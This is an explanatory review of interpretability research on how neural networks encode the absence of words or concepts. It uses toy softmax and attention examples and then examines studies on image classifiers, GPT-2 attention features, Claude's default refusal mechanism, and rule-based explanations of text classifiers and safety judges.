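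## How a network can respond to something missing

If adding "key" to a post changes its category, the absence of "key" mattered, but the change doesn't show how. A network with a unit that is active when "key" is missing may give the same answers as a network with no such unit.

### Two networks with the same outputs

In a bag-of-words network, each unit in the first layer multiplies every input value by a weight and adds up the results. An absent word has a value of 0, so it adds 0 to the sum, whatever its weight.

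Take an invented network with only two categories. In one post, the words that are present give electronics a score of 1.0 and cryptography a score of 0.5. If "key" occurs, it adds 3 to the cryptography score. The softmax layer then turns the two scores into probabilities:

| Post | Electronics score | Cryptography score | Probability of electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "key" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
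| With "key" | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.08 |

This network, called the direct network below, chooses electronics only because "key" is missing, but none of its units detects that the word is missing. Its calculation for the post without "key" would be the same if the word were not in its vocabulary.

We can get the same probabilities from a network with one extra unit, h:

h = max(0, 1 - key)

The 1 is a bias, a constant that the unit receives whatever the input is. So h is on by default, and "key" switches it off. The scores are now:

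- electronics = -2 + 3 × h
- cryptography = 0.5

Without "key", h is 1 and the scores are 1.0 and 0.5. With "key", h is 0 and the scores are -2 and 0.5. Softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is the same as before in both cases, so the probabilities are again 0.62 and 0.08. We call this the default-on network.

Neither an insertion test nor the gradient can distinguish these networks. In the post without "key", the gradient of the electronics probability with respect to "key" is about -0.71 in both. We have to look at h or change it to see the difference. If we set h to 0 while "key" is still missing, the probability of electronics drops to 0.08, as if the word were there. The direct network has no unit we could switch off to get this effect.

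### The definition of an encoded absence

*What is Missing?*, by Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, gives a general definition that covers units like h. A unit encodes the absence of a concept, in the context of a particular input, if:

activation with the concept present < activation with the concept absent

A unit responds to the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation while the rest of the input stays the same. This definition is causal, so it's not enough that the unit tends to be active in inputs that lack the concept. A concept is usually something a person would recognize, such as a dog's snout, but formally it can be any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way.

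Hesse and colleagues construct a unit, h, that encodes the absence of a concept, which proves that neural networks can encode absences. Such a unit needs a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation for that weight to suppress. In h, the weight is -1 and the positive activation comes from the bias. The activation could also come from another concept or from an average over the previous layer.

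Some fruit fly neurons combine two concepts in this way. Rightward motion excites them and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so this helps the fly distinguish a predator from something that is only moving to the right.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used the same combination in their 1943 logical model of neural networks. *Computer Simulation of Neural Networks Using Spreadsheets* (2018) points out that they gave no example of a plain "not". Their inhibited neuron fires if neuron 1 fired a moment earlier and neuron 2 did not, so the positive activation comes from neuron 1.

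### Before and after softmax

In the direct network, the electronics score is 1.0 with or without "key", so the score doesn't encode the word's absence. The electronics probability does encode it. Adding the word lowers the probability from 0.62 to 0.08 because softmax divides by a total that includes the cryptography score. Hesse and colleagues mention this kind of normalization as an alternative to a negative weight. In the default-on network, both h and the electronics score encode the absence before softmax.

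Every classifier that compares scores performs a weak kind of elimination, which is enough to satisfy the definition at the output. An encoded absence in an earlier unit is therefore more informative about the particular network.

Adding the same number to every score before softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "key" could add 3 to cryptography, subtract 3 from electronics, or add 1.5 to one and subtract 1.5 from the other, all with the same effect. Ordinary training favours the last version because it adjusts each category's score according to how far its probability is from the correct value, and these adjustments add up to 0 across the categories. In a network with a single layer, when a training post increases the weight from "key" to cryptography, the word's weights to the other categories decrease by the same total amount. A real version of the direct network would therefore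 probably have a negative weight from "key" to electronics, and its electronics score would also encode the word's absence.

### The green-pixel network

Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to recognize whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or a mixture of the two on a black background, and half of the 20,000 training images also had one green pixel. The network had two hidden units, two outputs and no biases. It did not always learn the task, so they trained it five times and used the best result.

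In the trained network, one hidden unit responded to red and blue and the other to green. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from the red-blue unit and a negative weight from the green unit, as in the construction.

This output responds to red and blue pixels unless a green pixel suppresses it. It does not detect the absence of green in general. A completely black image has no green pixels, but the output would be 0 because the network has no biases.

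The output for "green pixel" had the reverse weights. Red pixels lowered it, so it encoded their absence, even though the number of red and blue pixels did not affect the correct answer. An encoded absence may therefore be a side effect of how training distributes the weights rather than a useful clue.

### Looking for encoded absences in larger networks

Standard explanation methods rarely reveal that a network has encoded the absence of a concept. Attribution methods score the parts of an input by their influence on an output, so they have nothing to score where a concept is missing. Another common method looks for the inputs that activate a unit most, but these tend not to contain anything that suppresses it.

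Hesse and colleagues propose reversing both methods. They compute the attribution for one category on inputs from other categories, where the suppressing concept is more likely to be present, and look for the inputs that activate a unit least. The first idea would be easy to try on text. In the direct network, the gradient of the electronics probability with respect to "key", multiplied by the value of "key", is 0 for the post without the word and about -0.21 for the post with it. The attribution therefore shows the influence of "key" on electronics only in the post that the network assigns to cryptography.

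They used the second idea on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each photograph and measured the unit again. The table shows the average activation:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
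|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | -0.14 | -0.18 | -0.24 | -0.17 |

Any patch covers part of the photograph and adds an unnatural edge, so random patches served as a comparison. In VGG19, random patches lowered the average activation only from 2.98 to 2.68, while the least activating patches lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50, the effect was also large in the first and last of the four stages tested, but smaller in the middle two.

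The least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that encoded absences are a systematic property of image classifiers. Their conclusion seems right, but the results also show how broad the definition of an encoded absence is. If a unit has both positive and negative weights, some picture will nearly always lower its activation. The more important questions are which pictures do so and whether the network's answer changes.

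Hesse and colleagues found that units important for one category often had least activating image patches from a similar category. For example, a unit important for the Border Collie responded less when the image contained parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog. These examples look more consistent than they are, because the researchers chose three patches for each unit by hand from a set of eight, and the full sets they printed contained several different concepts.

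To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers took photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly and added patches that suppressed the most important unit for each one. The prediction changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows part of a Leonberger, for example, also gives the network evidence for that breed. When the researchers prevented the patches from increasing the activation of any unit, the prediction changed for only 8.2% of the photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone can therefore change a prediction, but most of the original effect came from the activation the patches added.

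An insertion test on text has the same problem. Adding "medication" to a post may weaken the evidence for electronics, strengthen the evidence for medicine, or both. If the predicted category changes, the word's absence mattered to the prediction, but the change alone doesn't show that any electronics unit encoded that absence.

### NOT terms in descriptions of units

A NOT in the description of an individual unit does not necessarily mean that the unit encodes an absence. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced a method that describes each unit with a logical formula. One unit in an image classifier got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

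The method compares the places where a unit is active with the places where a formula is true. For images, a unit counts as active where its activation is in the top 0.5%, and human annotations show where each concept appears. The score is called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (cases where the unit is active and the formula is true) / (cases where at least one of these holds)

The search starts with single concepts and lengthens the formulas one concept at a time, using AND, OR and NOT. At each step, it keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU.

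Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and determines whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The formula for one unit requires "nobody" in the hypothesis and no "hair", adverb or "'s" in the premise. The first condition makes sense because "nobody" is strongly associated with contradiction in the data. The condition "NOT hair" looks much more like "moon = 0" in the newsgroup rules.

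A search could easily add "AND NOT hair" to a unit's formula because the condition raises the intersection over union (IoU). Suppose that the unit is active for 100 sentence pairs, "nobody" occurs in 150, and both are true of 90. The IoU is 90/160, or about 0.56. If "AND NOT hair" excludes 12 of the 60 pairs that contain "nobody" but don't activate the unit, and only one of the 90 that do, the IoU rises to 89/148, or about 0.60, so the search would favour the longer formula. This calculation uses no information about how the unit responds when someone adds "hair" to a premise.

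Hesse and colleagues tested the NOT terms for images by pasting in patches that contained the excluded concept. The search had not found a NOT term for every unit, so they measured random patches again for the units that had one:

| Network | Random patch | Patch with the concept after NOT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.53 | 2.51 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On average, the concepts named in NOT terms suppressed the units no more than random patches did. The formulas may have correctly described where the units were active, but their NOT terms did not identify what suppressed the units.

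This is an average, so some NOT terms could still be causal. Mu and Andreas found a promising case. When they made the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". The unit for water that is not blue contributed strongly to the prediction "swimming hole", so the blue water may have changed the prediction by suppressing that unit. But they didn't report the unit's activation, and blue water could also have been direct evidence for a grotto.

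The researchers tested the presence condition in the sentence network by changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the network then wrongly predicted a contradiction. They report no similar test for "hair". They also warn against treating their formulas as "causal proof" that a network encodes a concept.

A successor to the method, *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), uses a model to annotate concepts, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of human annotations. It still computes "AND NOT" from the overlap between marked areas, so its NOT terms have the same limitation.

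### A bias that depends on absence

An encoded absence can also make a bias harder to remove. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many benign lesions appear next to a colourful patch. A network can learn to use the patch as a shortcut and ignore the lesion.

Hesse and colleagues created an extreme version of this bias. In their training data, every benign image had a colourful patch and no malignant image did. They first tried an existing remedy, which penalizes the network during training if the patch influences the output for the correct category. Since only benign images had patches, this in effect penalized any influence on the benign output. They then added a second penalty for the patch's influence on the malignant output. The table shows the average accuracy for the two categories:

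| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Penalty for the benign output | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Penalties for both outputs | 89% | 59% | 81% |

With the first penalty alone, the network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. The patch counted less strongly for "benign" than before, but it still counted against "malignant", so the network was still using the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer.

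The second penalty raised the 17% to 43%. On images without patches, the network's average accuracy of 81% matched that of a network trained on unbiased data, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they had removed the bias. But the network recognized 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so adding one still cut its success rate by about half, which means the bias was reduced but not removed. The three methods ranked the same with a vision transformer and, when the patches were on malignant images, with a weaker bias in the training data.

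A text classifier could have the same problem. The newsgroup classifier that used "Posting" as a sign of atheism might also have used the word's absence as a sign of Christianity. Correcting only the atheism output would not necessarily fix this.

### Features that a familiar name suppresses

Hesse and colleagues experimented only on images and left language models to future work. Other researchers had already found a default-on mechanism in a language model, although the missing thing was not a word.

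In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. They broke down its internal activity into features, patterns that often have a recognizable meaning. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of such a person. Features that respond to almost any question from a user had activated a group of "can't answer" features.

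When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. The model refuses by default, and the name Batkin doesn't suppress the refusal, so the model doesn't need to detect that Batkin is unfamiliar.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had reported similar effects. Its interventions could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or films, or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

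This account of the mechanism is probably incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes refusal simply as the default behaviour, which the experiments support for the examples studied.

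An absence condition would describe this default refusal poorly, because it would need a separate term, such as "NOT Michael Jordan", for every person the model recognizes. The rule "Refuse, unless the name is familiar" is much shorter and closer to the experimental results.

### How attention can produce an encoded absence

In a transformer, one word can also reduce the effect of another through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads. For the token it is processing, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up information from the tokens according to these weights. The weights add up to 1, so if one token gets more weight, the others get less.

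Suppose that a head's output depends on one important word with a score of 2, and that three other tokens have a score of 0. The important word's weight is:

exp(2) / (exp(2) + 3 × exp(0)) = 7.39 / 10.39 ≈ 0.71

Now add a distractor, a word that attracts attention away from the important one, with a score of 4:

| Token | Score | Weight without distractor | Weight with distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
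| Important word | 2 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Each of three other tokens | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Distractor | 4 | | 0.84 |

The important word is still in the text, but the head now receives much less information from it. If the head's output equals the important word's attention weight, the output falls from 0.71 to 0.11. By the definition above, the head encodes the absence of the distractor. It does not need a negative weight to do this, since the output falls even if the distractor itself adds nothing to it. Normalization causes the drop, as it does for the electronics probability in the direct network.

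Adding another token would lower the important word's weight from 0.71 to 0.65 even if that token's score were 0, so a test of distractors also needs neutral control words.

### Absence rules in GPT-2 small

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break down a model's internal activity into features. They then tried to explain each attention head's output features with rules about its input features. In the first layer, these input features correspond closely to particular tokens.

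They describe three kinds of rule:

- **Skipgram rule:** "[Canadian city] ... speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rule:** "Montreal ... speaks" suppresses "English".
- **Counting rule:** the effect depends on how often a word occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than another word.

The name "absence rule" is slightly confusing because the rule describes how "Montreal" suppresses "English" when it is present. Absence becomes a condition when we combine this rule with the skipgram rule, because a Canadian city then promotes "English" only if "Montreal" is absent.

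Friedman and colleagues identify distractors with two scores, both calculated from the model's weights. The value score measures how strongly an earlier feature promotes or suppresses the output feature when it receives attention. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token directs attention to the earlier feature. They start with the pair of features that best explains the output feature. A third feature is a distractor if it meets two conditions:

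1. Its attention score with the current token's feature is higher than that of the original earlier feature.
2. Its value score is below 0.

In one example, an output feature in the first layer responds to "com" at the end of a web address. It is active when "://" occurs earlier in the text, but not in the printed example of a Twitter address. The scores suggest why:

| Earlier token | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
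|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | -0.007 | 0.097 |

The value score for "twitter" is negative but very close to 0, so the word seems to barely oppose the output feature directly. It mostly draws attention away from "://", like the distractor in the invented example.

The bag-of-words condition "twitter = 0" would not describe this feature exactly. In GPT-2, a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. If "twitter" occurs after the web address, it cannot affect the feature at "com", but it would still make the condition false.

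Friedman and colleagues also ran an insertion test, because the scores alone don't prove that distractors suppress anything. They took texts in which a skipgram activated a first-layer feature and added its distractor token at the beginning, once or several times. The average activation fell as they added more copies. This is good evidence of suppression, but they don't report a comparison with neutral tokens, so part of the drop could come from making the text longer. They also measured only the output features, so the test doesn't show how often a distractor changes the model's next word.

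### How common the absence rules are

Friedman and colleagues describe the frequency of absence rules in three different ways. The abstract says they occur in over a fourth of features, the introduction says over a third, and the results section says a majority.

The appendix clears up most of this. It gives the share of output features with at least one distractor in each of the model's twelve layers, and that share increases in the higher layers. In the first layer, "over a fourth" is a share of features and "over a third" is a share of skipgram features. Both can be true, although the appendix does not explain why the figures differ. "A majority" has no such restriction and seems to describe the whole model.

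In each case, the count shows only that the model's weights allow a distractor, not that one often appears in real text. The test is not very demanding, because there were 24,576 input features to search and a value score just below 0 was enough. In a separate measurement that is more informative about ordinary text, between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a feature's skipgram also contained its distractor, depending on the layer.

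Distractors are also easy to miss. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. For the web-address feature, those texts would contain many links but probably none to Twitter, and few readers would notice that Twitter links were missing.

A high score for a set of rules might not reveal the gap either. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 skipgram rules describe a majority of the features well. They tested the rules on texts that strongly activated a feature and on random texts that did not activate it. A random text is unlikely to contain a near miss such as a Twitter link, so a rule without the exception would score only slightly lower. They acknowledge that this kind of test is better at finding cases that the rules miss than cases that the rules wrongly include.

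### When the number of words matters

Some effects depend on how often words occur, so no combination of presence and absence conditions can describe them. Suppose that words A and B have the same attention score, but A has a value of +1 and B has a value of -1. If all other tokens have a value of 0, the sign of the head's output depends on:

(number of times A occurs) - (number of times B occurs)

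A text with two As and one B gives a positive output, and a text with one A and two Bs gives a negative one. Both texts contain both words, so the rule "A AND NOT B" is false for both and can't distinguish them.

Friedman and colleagues found a simpler counting effect in the first layer of GPT-2 small, where one feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times. The presence condition "games = 1" would be true of every text containing the word, so it would not explain the differences in activation.

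### "A and not B" and "A, unless B suppresses it"

We can describe the web-address feature in two ways:

- The feature is active if "://" comes before "com" and "twitter" does not.
- The feature is active if "://" comes before "com", unless "twitter" suppresses it.

If we treat the feature as either on or off, the two descriptions are logically the same. But the "unless" version also describes a mechanism, so it implies predictions that the "and not" version doesn't. One is that adding "twitter" lowers the activation more than adding a neutral word does. Another is that the activation recovers if an experimenter leaves "twitter" in the text but prevents the head from attending to it. In the invented attention example, blocking the distractor would raise the important word's weight from 0.11 back to 0.71.

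The "and not" version could be true without any suppression, perhaps because the texts with "twitter" happen to lack something else the feature needs. This may have happened with many of the NOT terms that Hesse and colleagues tested.

An "unless" description can also give the wrong mechanism. In the default-on network, "key" switches off a unit that supports electronics. In the direct network, the electronics score stays at 1.0, so "electronics, unless 'key' suppresses it" is true only of the final probability. It would be more accurate to say "electronics, unless 'key' raises the cryptography score above it." The condition "key = 0" fits both networks.

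## Word rules compared with evidence inside the network

The condition "key = 0" describes the words in a text, but a network that reads embeddings may also respond to the text's meaning. In 2025 and 2026, several groups therefore wrote rules about activity inside a network or concepts in the text, and some compared these with rules about literal words. The word rules usually matched the network's predictions less closely, though in a few cases they did about as well.

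### What a test for one word misses

Here is a sentence from an invented hospital note: "By morning he was septic, and the antibiotics were not helping." All three of these word conditions are true of it:

| Condition | What it misses |
|---|---|
| sepsis = 0 | "Septic" means that the patient has sepsis. |
| helping = 1 | "Not" reverses the meaning of "helping". |
| worse = 0 | The sentence as a whole describes a patient who is getting worse. |

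The first absence condition fails to detect the concept because the note uses a different form of the word. Synonyms cause the same problem, as with "discomfort" and "pain = 0". A longer list of synonyms would not fix the third condition, because no single word in the sentence means "worse".

Single-word conditions also lose word order, so they can't distinguish "The antibiotics worked before the infection spread" from "The infection spread before the antibiotics worked".

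Whether these gaps matter depends on the network. The 2018 newsgroup network read a bag of words, so a rule that tested for an exact word at least tested something in the network's input. A language model, however, can treat "septic" and "sepsis" as nearly the same and treat "helping" differently after "not".

### Reading words from inside a classifier

J-Miner, Gao and colleagues' method, keeps the readable form of word rules but takes the words from inside the network. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

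A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, and updates it in every layer. The lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state in a middle layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. These effects, averaged over many texts, form a matrix called the Jacobian. The lens then converts the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary:

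scores = U × Norm(J × h)

Here h is the hidden state, J is the average Jacobian for that layer, Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix the model uses to turn a final state into word scores.

A high score for "bad" doesn't mean that the text contains "bad". According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), the lens's inventors interpret the top words as those the model is "poised to verbalize". In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the scores as an approximate average of the model's future readouts. The lens also works only with single tokens, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so it can't show a concept like "blood poisoning" as one entry.

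Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of nine classification tasks. For the six tasks with two categories, J-Miner works as follows:

1. Apply the lens to every token of the text in layers 14 to 22, and read the final layer directly.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring words at each token in each layer. Discard words from the instructions and the names of the categories, such as "positive" or "toxic".
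3. Count a word as active for the whole text if it is on any of these short lists.
4. Drop words that are active in fewer than 3% of the texts, and rank the rest by how much more often they are active for one predicted category than for the other.
5. Take the top 16 as internal variables and fit a rule to the classifier's predictions.

The rule is either a linear scorecard, which adds up the weights of the active variables, or a Boolean rule with at most five conditions joined by AND and OR. Gao and colleagues measured fidelity on separate test texts, so their figures are more informative about new texts than those from the 2018 newsgroup study.

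### How well each kind of rule imitates the classifier

For comparison, they built scorecards from literal words, using the same texts, the same ranking method and the same number of variables. The table gives the fidelity of both, along with the fidelity of always giving the classifier's most common answer:

| Task | Most common answer | 16 literal words | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
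| SMS spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 47.7% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| SNIPS-3 (three types of request) | 33.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| SNIPS-7 (seven types of request) | 14.0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |

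Internal variables did better even against twice as many words. Over the first five tasks, 16 internal variables averaged 91.6%, while 32 literal words averaged 74.6%. This comparison excludes sarcasm, where only 24 words were common enough. Internal variables also did better in every comparison across six classifier models and four of the tasks.

Word rules do very well on spam and on SNIPS-3, a set of requests to a voice assistant. Spam messages and simple requests probably use a fairly small set of telltale words. For toxicity, the word rule is barely better than always giving the most common answer, since people can be abusive in many different words. Neither kind of rule does well on HateXplain.

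The internal variables are rarely active because of a matching word. In the six two-category tasks, the variable's name appeared in the text in only 9.8% of activations on average. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards using only the activations without a match, average fidelity was 88.6%, compared with 88.8% using all activations. Using only the activations with a match, it fell to 63.3%.

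Even for spam, where rules based on literal words closely match the classifier's predictions, only 5.8% of activations matched a word in the message. A word rule that predicts the classifier's output well therefore doesn't show that the classifier responds to those exact words.

However, "non-literal" is a broad category. Gao and colleagues counted an activation as literal if the text contained the variable's name, even inside a longer word, so "badly" would match "bad" but "worst" would not match "worse". The 9.8% figure therefore doesn't distinguish an abstract concept from a synonym or a different form of the same word.

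The comparison also favors internal variables because one variable can respond to many different words. The toxicity variable "hate", for example, was active at both "dark" and "shameless" in one comment. A rule with 16 such variables may therefore depend on hundreds of words, while the word rule it is compared with has exactly 16. J-Miner also had between 521 and 6,550 candidates to choose from in each task, far more than the 24 words available for sarcasm. The results show that a short list of words usually imitates these classifiers poorly. Testing whether this is true of word presence in general would require fitting a bag-of-words model with a full vocabulary to the same predictions, and Gao and colleagues don't report one.

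### Words and concepts in explanations of AI judges

Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) got more mixed results from a comparison in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. They wrote rules to explain how two language models, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, judge whether a text is harmful. Their rules are about concepts, such as "weapon making request", and have a BECAUSE part and a DESPITE part. For example, the explanation might be that a judge labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" as harmful because of the weapon request and despite the video game context.

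To explain one verdict, a separate language model suggests concepts for and against it. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge, and another language model checks whether those words support each concept. A program called GloVE then merges the explanations of many verdicts into a set of general rules.

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to important words. The table shows how often each set of rules agreed with the judge:

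| Collection of texts | Granite: concepts | Granite: words | LlamaGuard: concepts | LlamaGuard: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

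The concept rules are much better on average for Granite, but for LlamaGuard the word rules match or beat them on six of the seven collections.

But the word rules' success with LlamaGuard is less impressive than it looks. On XSTest they agree with the judge 63% of the time but have an F-score of only 0.08, so they miss nearly all cases of one verdict, presumably "harmful". On OpenAIMod their F-score is 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the concept rules. On AgentHarm, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, LlamaGuard probably labels almost everything as harmful, so a rule that always answers "harmful" would do very well.

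Small differences in the table also mean little. In a second experiment with the same judge and method, GloVE's score for Granite on HarmBench was 0.93 instead of 0.98.

Neither method examines the judge's internals. GloVE gets its concepts from another language model that reads the same text, so its higher fidelity for Granite doesn't show that Granite uses those concepts. Gajcin and colleagues describe the concepts as causally sufficient to flip the verdict, but the procedure never tests this by adding or removing a concept and running the judge again.

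The DESPITE part also works strangely in the general rules, because a rule can't apply unless the text contains its despite-term. For example, "harmful IF weapon request DESPITE video game" applies only if the text contains both concepts, so a plain request for a weapon would need a different rule.

One experiment suggests that exact words may matter more to the judges than to the concept rules. Gajcin and colleagues had a language model replace words in the texts with synonyms. Granite's accuracy on OpenAIMod fell by 0.24, while the accuracy of the rules that explain it fell by only 0.07. The rules apparently missed much of Granite's sensitivity to wording. Gajcin and colleagues present the rules' robustness as a strength, which it would be in a classifier, but an explanation should change when the judge's decisions change. They measured only accuracy on the altered texts, so the exact loss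 of fidelity is unknown.

The concept rules didn't help people much either. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw concept rules predicted the judge's verdicts correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw word rules.

### What NOT means in a rule about internal activity

J-Miner's condition "NOT bad" means only that the program did not find "bad" among the top three words at any token in the layers it inspected. This differs from the word condition "bad = 0", and Gao and colleagues warn against reading "NOT bad" as meaning the opposite of "bad".

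Suppose the lens ranks "awful", "terrible", "worse" and "bad" in that order at one token, and "bad" appears nowhere else. Then "NOT bad" is true, even though the readout is strongly negative. UNRAVEL's rules have a similar problem, because a 0 in them can mean that a word was present but ranked too low.

The strength of "NOT bad" also depends on the length of the text, because each token provides up to 30 names, three in each of ten layers. A 10-token tweet has at most 300 chances to activate "bad", while a 400-token film review has up to 12,000, so the condition is much stronger for the review.

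For example, Gao and colleagues apply the sentiment classifier's rules to the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The Boolean rule for a positive verdict requires "bad" and "worse" to be inactive, but both are active, so the rule gives a negative verdict, as the classifier does. The text does not contain "worse", so the word condition "worse = 0" would be true while the internal condition "NOT worse" is false. The variable "amazing" is also active, at the token "soooo", although the review is clearly negative.

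The linear scorecard gives the same result without any absence conditions. "Amazing" adds to the score, "bad" and "worse" subtract more, and an inactive variable contributes nothing. Its fidelity on the sentiment task is 84.3%, compared with 81.8% for the Boolean rule, although it can use 16 variables and the Boolean rule only five. The NOT terms come from the form of the Boolean rule, so they don't show that the classifier encodes the absence of "bad".

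Rules can also contain few NOT terms because of how a program chooses their conditions. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) wrote rules about individual neurons in a small transformer that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each emotion and layer, they chose the 15 neurons whose activation above a threshold best separated that emotion from the others. They counted a neuron as on when it was above its threshold. They then recorded every on-off pattern found for the emotion and used a decision tree to reduce them to shorter rules.

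The final rules rarely contain a NOT. Geng and colleagues conclude that the neurons act more like "selective filters" for particular patterns than like units that suppress irrelevant ones. But their method selects neurons that are more active for the chosen emotion, which favors conditions that require a neuron to be on. A neuron that is less active for sad tweets, for example, would not be a candidate for sadness.

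A rule without NOT can also describe a network that responds to a missing word. In the default-on network from the previous section, the unit h is on when "key" is absent. The rule would be "IF h is on THEN electronics" in terms of neurons and "IF key = 0 THEN electronics" in terms of words. Both describe the same dependence, so the number of NOT terms is a poor measure of how often a network relies on absent words.

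### More faithful, or only a better fit?

J-Miner's rules seem more faithful than word rules because their variables come from the classifier itself, but internal activity could predict the output well simply because it is close to the output. In the extreme case, a rule based on the classifier's final scores would have perfect fidelity and explain nothing. Removing the category names reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because "amazing" and "bad" could stand in for "positive" and "negative".

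Some results suggest that the rules capture more than this. Gao and colleagues fitted rules using only layer 14, well before the final layer, and fidelity was still 83.0% for sentiment, 87.7% for IMDB and 89.0% for toxicity. But a readout of the category in that layer, taken at the position where the classifier eventually gives its answer, agreed with the final answer only 55% to 60% of the time.

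This is reassuring, but the two readouts come from different places. Because the instructions precede the text and specify what to judge, a provisional verdict could form at the text's tokens and reach the answer position later. The variables might then reflect that verdict instead of the evidence for it.

A rule that only picked up the true categories would do badly at predicting the classifier's answers when the classifier is wrong. The classifier was wrong in 281 cases across the six two-category tasks. The internal rules reproduced its wrong answer in 66.2% of these cases and the word rules in 50.9%, so the internal variables seem to contain information about this particular classifier.

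It is less clear that the variables' names mean anything. Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler lens that omits the Jacobian. Its average fidelity on four tasks was 90.8%, slightly higher than the Jacobian lens's 89.9%, even though only 24 of the simpler lens's 64 variables were complete English words. The others included tokens from other writing systems and fragments such as "erci" and "pekt". A sparse autoencoder, whose features have no names, reached 91.7%. The Jacobian lens makes the rules much easier to read, but the readable names don't make them more faithful.

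An experiment with a separate text reader shows even more clearly that fidelity can rise without a better account of the evidence. Gao and colleagues trained a small model to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be active in the classifier. They then fed these predictions into the same fixed scorecards:

| Source of the variables' values | Match with the real values (F-score) | Fidelity to the classifier |
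|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | exact | 88.8% |
| Reader trained only on the values | 0.686 | 91.1% |
| Reader also trained on the classifier's verdicts | 0.655 | 93.3% |

The least accurate values gave the highest fidelity, because most of the reader's errors moved the score towards the classifier's verdict. For the Twilight text, the verdict remained correct but the explanation was largely wrong, because the first reader left out "amazing" and added seven negative variables that were not active in the classifier.

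### Deleting the words behind a variable

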